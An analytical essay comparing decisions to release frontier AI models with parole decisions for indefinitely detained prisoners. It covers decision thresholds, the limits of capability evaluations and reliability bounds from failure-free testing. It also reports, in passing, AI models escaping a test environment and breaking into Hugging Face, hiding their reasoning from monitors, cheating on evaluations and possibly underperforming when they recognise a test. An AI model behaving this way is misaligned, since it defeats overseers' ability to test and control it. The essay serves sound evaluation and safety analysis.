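# Deciding whether to release AI systems and people whose danger cannot be measured

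## The release decision and its two possible errors

A release decision determines whether an AI system or a person may act outside the direct custody of the decision maker. AI developers make these decisions about their models, some of which may be able to help a user attack computer networks or build weapons. Courts and parole boards make them about people they judge dangerous. In both fields, decision makers often have to choose without a reliable estimate of the chance of grave harm, meaning harm so large or irreversible that nobody can repair it.

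In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an AI model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's evaluations and experts could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability in Astra, though the company did not claim that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's rules define that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

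In June 2006 a court convicted Christian Chambers of robbery, attempted robbery and possessing an imitation firearm, offences he had committed at 15 and 17. It set a tariff (the minimum term served as punishment) of two years. Twenty years later he had never left custody, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. His sentence is the juvenile form of imprisonment for public protection. *When public protection turns Kafkaesque* (O’Thomson, 2024) describes prisoners serving this type of sentence as locked up until they can prove to the Parole Board that they are no longer a danger.

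### The options, and who pays for a mistake

Whoever decides about Astra or Chambers can withhold release, wait, release under conditions or release fully. A decision maker who waits, rather than withholds, expects more evidence and plans to decide again when it arrives. A prisoner released under conditions is on licence and goes back to prison if he breaches it. For a model, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, access for selected users only, and hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's computers.

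A single policy can include most of these options. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models, had set conditions for publishing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) in future. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, DeepSeek must confirm a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights of a model that matches the leading closed systems in a dangerous field such as cyberattack. If it can't, it can delay the release, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities. DeepSeek assesses access through its own website separately, so it could withhold the weights and still sell the service.

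A release decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is treating a harmless system or person as dangerous, and a false negative is treating a dangerous one as harmless.

False negatives mostly harm strangers. The CCRC referred Marlon Chen's case to the Court of Appeal together with that of Chambers. Chen left prison in March 2020 and went back in 2022 after he was arrested and convicted of further firearms offences. The people exposed to those offences had no part in the decision to release him. Likewise, a hospital or power company would have had no part in the decision to release a model that made a successful attack on its systems possible.

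In the prison case, a false positive harms the prisoner. The Justice Gap's *Appeal judges overturn six indeterminate sentences* describes Jay Davis, who had been in custody for more than 15 years when the Court of Appeal replaced his indeterminate sentence with one of 18 months. This does not prove that Davis was a false positive, because the appeal concerned the weight that the sentencing judge had given to his youth, and nobody can observe what he would have done if he had been free. A dangerous person's actions after release may reveal that releasing him was a mistake, but a harmless person who is kept in prison has no way to show that detaining him was one. The same problem arises when a harmless model is kept on a closed server.

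With AI, a false positive affects more people. The developer loses revenue and users lose the system's benefits. Astra's benefits include defence, and OpenAI argues that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Firms that must keep confidential data on their own machines would lose access to DeepSeek's best models if the weights stayed private. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes both errors for a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI development. In its account, wrongly continuing leads to human extinction, while governments that wrongly halt forgo economic, scientific, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that did not sign. A country could recover much of the second loss later, so the first error is far worse, and a rule for choosing has to account for that difference.

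### Choosing when the probability is known

Suppose that releasing a harmless system is worth +10, releasing a dangerous one is worth -100, and withholding either one is worth 0. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −100 (false negative) |
| Withhold | 0 (false positive) | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous. The expected value of release is each payoff multiplied by its probability:

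10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*

Release is better than withholding when its expected value is above zero, which happens when *p* is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. More generally, if releasing a harmless system gains *G* and releasing a dangerous one loses *L*, the cut-off is *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the cut-off would drop to about 1 percent.

The rule is designed to allow false positives. At a probability of 15 percent, the decision maker withholds the system even though it is very probably harmless. Applied to 100 prisoners who each carry that probability, the rule would keep about 85 harmless people in prison to stop 15 dangerous ones. Anyone who finds this intolerable is objecting to the payoffs, particularly the payoff of zero for holding a harmless person.

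The cut-off also depends on whose payoffs go into the table. A developer that earned the 10 but bore only 10 of the 100 in damage, with the rest falling on others, would have a private cut-off of 10/20, or 50 percent. A parole board plausibly has the opposite bias, because it gains little when a released man lives quietly and takes the blame when he does not, which pushes its private cut-off towards zero. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers largely rely on thresholds that they each apply in their own way.

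The value of zero for withholding needs a caveat in the AI case too, because a withheld model can still do harm. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between the power of AI and human control over it widening dangerously fast. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. If withholding a dangerous model has a value of −20 instead of zero, release is right when 10 − 110*p* exceeds −20*p*, which raises the cut-off from 9 to 11 percent. The sensible response is to secure withheld models better rather than release them, and OpenAI did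 pause internal work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security controls.

Experiments can specify the missing number, which neither OpenAI nor the Parole Board is given. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) puts language models in the role of the person responsible for a launch. They earn points for success, lose points for failure after launch and get zero for delay or cancellation. The instructions also give the percentage of safety reports at this stage that contain problems requiring action.

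Without that line, suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability of danger from 1 to 30 percent. Release is worth +8.9 at 1 percent and −23 at 30 percent. The cut-off of 9 percent lies inside the range, so the rule gives no answer. Picking a middle value does not help, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The ordinary average is 15.5 percent, which means withhold, but the geometric mean, a natural choice for someone who thinks in multiples, is about 5.5 percent, which means release. Nothing in the evidence favours either average, so choosing one would in effect decide whether to release.

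### Why the probability may be missing

The economist Frank Knight drew the relevant distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the decision maker knows the odds or can work them out, as with dice or with fires in a large stock of insured houses. Under uncertainty there is no sound basis for any odds. Deep uncertainty is a current name for a situation in which nobody can defend a single probability for the outcomes. (Safety engineers use "risk" differently, for the combination of how severe a harm is and how likely.)

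Release decisions are difficult partly because "dangerous" can refer both to capability, what a system or person is able to do, and to propensity, how readily they do it given the chance. For Chambers, the question is entirely one of propensity, since almost any adult is able to commit a robbery. For Astra, the question is mainly one of capability, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do and much of the relevant propensity belongs to its future users. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection against those users. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

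The probability of danger is the chance that a model has the capability multiplied by the chance that someone uses a capable model to cause grave harm. If these are 20 percent and 40 percent, the probability of danger is 8 percent and the rule allows release. If the second chance is 60 percent instead, the probability of danger is 12 percent and the rule forbids release. A developer that says only that it cannot rule out a capability has therefore not yet said how probable the harm is.

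For people, the usual starting point is the base rate, the share of a group that would cause the harm. If 50 in every 1,000 comparable prisoners commit a grave offence after release, someone who knows nothing else about a prisoner in the group should start from 5 percent. But the rate depends on which prisoners count as comparable. Chambers belongs to the groups of people convicted of robbery, people who offended as boys and men in their late thirties, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in each. Astra's natural comparison group is earlier models, but it is a poor one because OpenAI had placed those models below the level it could not rule out for Astra.

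Sometimes the base rate is missing because the event is too rare. Ziosi and colleagues report that historical data on severe and improbable harms from frontier AI are sparse or absent. There is no relevant record of loss of human control over an AI system. Experts can estimate the risk instead, but the limits of that technique in this field remain underexplored, and a score on a scale can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers describe a risk in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. This avoids false precision, but nobody can tell from the word "unlikely" whether the probability is above or below 9 percent.

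An unreliable test is a different problem, because it may produce plenty of results while leaving doubt about what they measure. Testers who make too little effort to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate them, and studies suggest that outside assessors who see only a model's outputs miss risks. Prison assessments can have the same problem. O’Thomson relays the case of a man serving an indefinite sentence who could not take a compulsory risk-reduction course because he could not read or write. The gap in his file reflected his illiteracy, so a board that treated it as evidence of danger would have been measuring the wrong thing.

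The case may also be new. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, which concerns the odds of known events, because many of the possible harms have neither happened nor been thought of, so nobody can list them. The closest precedent is terrorism insurance in the United States, where the law requires insurers to project losses from attacks that have never happened. These projections are useful, but they cover only scenarios that somebody has thought of. Individuals present a milder version of this problem. The court that sentenced Chambers assessed a teenager, but the Parole Board now has to assess a man who has spent practically his whole adult life in custody, and it has no record of how he lives outside.

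More testing is the obvious remedy for an unreliable test, provided the new test is better. It helps much less when the harm is rare, because a useful record may take decades to build up, and testers cannot search for a harm nobody has thought of.

### How far a person and a model are alike

The decisions about Astra and Chambers are alike in form. In both, assessors must infer how the subject will behave after release from how it behaves in custody, where it has different opportunities and they are watching. The subject may also be adapting its behaviour to the assessment. Prisoners know that release depends on appearing safe. Axios sources cited by IBTimes UK say some unreleased models have concealed how they reach their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Such test results deserve less trust, whatever we believe about a model's inner life.

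Releasing a person differs from releasing an AI system because a person has a right to be free. Once he has served his punishment, the state must justify keeping him, whereas a developer owes its model no such justification. This is why the United Nations can examine one British case as possible arbitrary detention, as The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail* reports. It is also why a government can call imprisonment for public protection (IPP) sentences an injustice and promise to end them while still speaking of balancing fairness with public safety, as the Prime Minister's Office does in *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026).

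The payoffs can include the right to liberty, at least roughly. Suppose that holding a harmless person has a payoff of −40 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Releasing him is now better than holding him by 50, and the cut-off rises to 50/150, or 33 percent. The range of 1 to 30 percent, which left the decision about a model open, is entirely below this cut-off, so the rule favors release. An estimate too imprecise to settle one decision may therefore be good enough for another. Many lawyers would reply that a right can't be weighed against other quantities. If so, the rule shouldn't be used for prisoners at all, whatever number is assigned to liberty.

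AI models also differ from prisoners in that they can be copied, which changes the risk of releasing them. If 1,000 prisoners are released and each has an independent 5 percent chance of committing a grave offence, about 50 of them will do so. If 1,000 copies of one model are released and that model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, there is a 95 percent chance that no copies are dangerous and a 5 percent chance that all of them are. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but a society can plan for about 50 offenders in a way that it cannot plan for a small chance of 1,000 dangerous copies. Copying does help testers, because they can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, which a parole board cannot do with a prisoner.

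A developer can monitor or shut off a model that it hosts, just as the police can return a released prisoner to custody, as they did with Chen. It loses most of that control once it publishes the weights, because others can then run the model on their own hardware. They can also retrain it. Ziosi and colleagues find that current methods for removing a harmful ability mostly suppress it, and that a determined user can bring it back with further training. A developer that publishes weights is therefore deciding about every version that someone could later make from them, including versions it has never tested.

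## Why tests of AI models do not show what a model cannot do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers use these tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which they must apply stronger safeguards. For some years, the results also provided a simple argument for release. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described it in January 2025: a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release, and low scores show that it can't. The weak part of this argument is the claim that low scores show what a model can't do.

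### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which is an account of how an ability could lead to serious harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used two threat models when it examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. In one, AI automates AI research, which speeds up the development of even more capable systems. In the other, a model copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there.

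Testers cannot let a model do either of these for real, so they choose tasks that stand in for the harm. METR uses software tasks that people have also completed, and it records how long those people took. Testers then try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. They write instructions, allow a number of attempts and give the model a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that lets it run commands and use tools.

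METR reports its score as a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It gets this by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rates. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the horizon came out at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

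The final step, comparing the score with the threshold, takes judgement because a horizon of under three hours does not directly measure whether a model could escape onto other computers. METR rated this model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors because the score lay on the existing trend and METR saw no change in the model's design, training incentives or means of acting that was critical to the risk.

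### What a failed test can prove

If a model breaks into a test network, we know it can break into that network, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat a score as a lower bound on a model's ability. That ability is the best result that any way of using the model could produce, and testers try only some of those ways. Errors in the test aside, their best result can't exceed the true maximum and may fall short of it.

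A model's failure on a test is still evidence that it lacks a capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to expose the capability. In the earlier example, a model had a 20 percent chance of having a dangerous capability and a 60 percent chance of harmful use, so the probability of danger was 12 percent, above the cut-off of 9 percent. If the model then fails a test that would expose the capability nine times out of ten when it is present, the 20 percent falls to 2.4 percent and the probability of danger to about 1.5 percent, so the developer should release the model. If the test would expose the capability only one time in four, the 20 percent falls to about 16 percent and the probability of danger is still about 9.5 percent, so the developer should withhold it. Nobody has a reliable figure for that detection rate, and Barnett and Thiergart find no principled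 method for telling whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden capability. The amount of uncertainty depends on how tests go wrong.

### Weak elicitation, and two remedies

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently an AI system learns new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9 percent with a specialised one. These puzzles are not dangerous, but a test of hacking skill also runs through a harness and can understate a model's ability in the same way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about capability that omits how it was elicited is only a claim about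 a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions, because outsiders with a better harness or more computing power may get further.

One remedy is to act at a warning level well below the dangerous one. How long this safety margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models can complete, as measured by METR, has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a fourfold margin lasts eight months. If weak elicitation means that tests measured only half the task length the model can manage, four months remain.

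Barnett and Thiergart describe two further ways a margin can fail. The gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so that models gain both between one test and the next. A single improvement may also produce both abilities at once, leaving no warning. Testers can't tell how large a margin they need, because they don't know even roughly how large the error could be.

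Another remedy is to test the model without its safeguards. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of attack skills because it declines to try. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing the model both with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards approximates what someone would have after stealing the weights or defeating the refusals. Testing the version with safeguards shows how well the refusals hold. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals might be fit to offer as a hosted service even if its weights should not be published.

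When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field, outside testers mostly had access only to the safeguarded versions. Since then, at least some have tested models with safeguards removed. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails in 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested later OpenAI models without their public protections against cyber misuse. This rules out refusal as the cause of a low score, but a poor harness could still be the cause, and Bowen and colleagues accept that testers cannot always draw out a model's full capabilities.

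### Tests that are too easy, and tests the model has seen

A test can locate the limit of a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model fails. Under the time horizon formula with *k* set to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 92 percent of one-hour tasks and a model with a 48-hour horizon at 98 percent, a difference that is hard to detect. On 24-hour tasks, they succeed 33 and 67 percent of the time. Nearly all the information therefore comes from the long tasks, but METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

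A week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest of them. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration in AI progress was real or a statistical artefact.

Harder tests may still not show a model's limits. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI stressed that this result shows only the minimum the model can do, and it believes the model's abilities probably go further. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its own suite, but the title of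 its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Contamination causes the opposite error. If test questions were in the training data, a model can answer them from memory. Suppose a model has seen 40 of a test's 100 questions. If it answers all 40 correctly and gets 30 of the other 60 right, it scores 70 percent, although its success rate on new questions is 50 percent. The score is then not even a sound lower bound on what the model can do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore requires reporting on contamination before a score can be read as capability. Memorised questions also stop separating strong models from weak ones, so a contaminated test becomes too easy sooner. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied questions, which help as long as they stay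 out of the next model's training data.

### Three results for one model

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that it got answers in a different way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

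The result depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a threshold were set at 40 hours, one working week. Sol's estimate is well below it under the standard method and above it under either of the others. Running the same tasks again would not settle which estimate to use, because the dispute is over what a cheating attempt shows. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly, when it may only have found a shorter route. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding holes in a test environment is itself a skill that would be useful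 in an attack. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. That is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, that it would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. The inference is reasonable and may well be right, but it relies on the trend to set an upper limit on Sol's ability, and the trend is least reliable for a model that breaks it.

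### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. The commentary also notes slightly worse results on some biology tests. Either a somewhat less able model or an equally able one that held back when it recognised a test would produce such results. The commentary raises the second possibility as a worry but does not claim to have shown it.

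*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalises the problem. A capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so behavioural tests put an upper bound on what a model can do only if the model cooperates. According to the paper, more elicitation by the same evaluator does not remove this limitation, but switching to an evaluator that can draw finer distinctions may. The paper's theorem shows that such imitation is possible but does not estimate how often real models do it.

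This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, it might be better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. METR does not think it could tell which through traditional testing before release. It would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

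Outside testers can raise the lower bound on a model's known capabilities by using methods that the developer did not think of. They may remain uncertain even with deep access, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain how to put it together.

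### From test tasks to real harm

These errors all concern how well a model does on the test tasks, but the tasks themselves may also be a poor guide to the harm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real work: in the tasks, a computer can score every answer, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight and few mistakes carry a penalty. The Zero Energy cyber test had similar gaps, with no real users and no team of defenders, and a technical error gave the models extra access at the start, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

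Real work can be much harder than test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. If he is right, a test score can be a lower bound on a model's ability at test tasks and still exaggerate the danger.

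The most direct evidence on this point comes from biology, where leading models outperform experts on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

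The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so.

Nine completions are too few to show that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size.

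Other results point to modest help. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the trial tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit.

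For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 such novices would finish with the internet alone, about 87 would finish with AI, but the interval covers any number from 46 to 155. The right decision about release would be quite different at 46 than at 155.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for these people with these models, but it does not show what more skilled users would achieve. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. But the heaviest users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what beginners lack is hard to convey in text. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, either of which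 could stop a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Abilities added after release

The AI group's tools changed during the trial because new models came out on days 28 and 35. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have since significantly reduced errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task the participants' models often got wrong.

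An old model can also gain abilities. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them given several attempts. The rise from 5 to 71 percent is about fourteenfold, which a fourfold safety margin would not have covered. Further training can have a similar effect.

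Business Standard reports that developers increasingly test throughout development instead of relying on a final check before launch. They can also test again whenever a better harness appears. Repeating a test helps only if the test has improved, since rerunning an old harness would have kept producing scores near 5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. The developer must also be able to act on the result, which is mostly impossible once the weights are public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore says that in such cases the duty to test elicitation applies before release. According to Fakti.bg, AISI expects that in 2027 models with published weights may have cyber abilities comparable to those of GPT-6.2 Astra.

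## How much a record without failures can prove

Besides testing what a system can do, a decision maker can look at how often it has failed, meaning how often it has done what it must not do. A developer might send a safeguarded model thousands of requests and find that it never gives dangerous help, and a prisoner might go for years without violence. A record without failures supports a definite claim about safety, but when the possible harm is grave, that claim is usually far weaker than the decision requires.

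### The bound from a clean record

Let *p* be the chance of failure in a single trial. Suppose that it stays the same throughout and that no trial affects another. The chance that *n* trials in a row pass is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 percent, 300 trials all pass only about 5 percent of the time. Someone who has seen 300 clean trials can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To get the general rule, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, so that *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is

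*p* < 3/*n*

Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that this kind of confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing such a record. It is not the probability that the system is safe.

Suppose that people will use a model a million times after release, and that the developer wants the chance of even one grave failure to stay below 0.1 percent. For rates this small, that chance is about a million times *p*, so *p* must be below one in a billion. By the rule above, showing this takes three billion trials without a failure, which would take one copy of the model 95 years at one trial a second.

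An advantage of testing software is that a thousand copies would need only five weeks. But a person or a program has to judge three billion answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on two decades of work on this problem. They noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that marks the results. If that program cannot recognise some kind of failure, more trials will not reveal it.

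One failure during testing raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an older result that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start a new count. A developer that patches its model after each successful attack and reports only the clean trials since the last patch is using the less cautious method.

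### How engineers reached the limit

Aircraft designers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is reasonable, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

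In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they run a single copy, or 114 years if they run 10,000.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as testers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third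 of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculate how likely a system is to keep running without failure when nothing is known about it except its clean record. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through a further *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand and about a 0.1 percent chance of another million. Counting separate uses instead of hours gives a similar result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* gives an example that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After 4,602 clean uses, the chance of a failure is 1 percent in the next 46 uses and 18 percent in the next 1,000.

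The best-known application is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars must drive without failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no worse than American drivers. Their time estimates assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time needed |
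|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |

A clean record is thus good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare ones. The last row is optimistic because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about 46 days, but putting 10,000 cars on public roads is already a large release. When harms are rare, much of the evidence needed to justify a release can therefore be gathered only after it has begun.

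Because of these results, some engineers now reject any attempt to put probabilities on design faults, while others have cited the results to defend certifying systems that have not been shown to meet the required rate. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They point out that they never proposed one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. When the evidence falls short, they think the decision maker should withhold the system, release it while openly admitting that confidence is limited, or set a lower requirement and defend it as a political judgement about acceptable risk. This seems right, and it applies equally to an AI developer that cannot run three billion trials.

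### Adding what is known beforehand

Assessors usually know something about a system besides its record, and Bayesian inference lets them combine the two. They state a prior, which is their beliefs before the test, and update it on the results. But the method normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can defend that much detail, and when failures are rare or absent, the parts of the prior they invented can determine the answer.

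Littlewood, Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *g*. Many complete priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the bound *b* that the assessor wants to claim.

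For a clean record, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. It places all the belief in a good system exactly at *g*, because a system at that rate is the least likely of the good ones to pass every trial. It places the remaining belief just above *b*, where a bad system is most likely to pass. When *g* is below *b*, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove then reduces to

confidence = *θ*(1 − *g*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

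The table applies this formula with a goal ten times stricter than the bound.

| Prior belief that the goal is met | Confidence in a 1% bound after 300 clean trials | Clean trials for 95% confidence in a 1% bound | Clean trials for 95% confidence in one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 569 | 5.7 billion |
| 50% | 94% | 326 | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 98% | 173 | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 99% | 83 | 0.8 billion |

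A modest prior and a few hundred trials can thus support a defensible claim about a rate of 1 percent. For a rate of one in a billion, an assessor with a prior belief of 90 percent would still need 830 million trials. With a prior belief of 95 percent, the assessor would need no trials, but the claim would then rest entirely on the prior.

The prior therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues would take the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that long use showed to be free of dangerous faults, then lower it somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. A self-driving car may contain a simple subsystem that only brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify this part by established methods even though they cannot verify the machine learning. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a simple control outside it, such as a block on network access. Two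 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, which is a reason not to start with a high prior for such controls.

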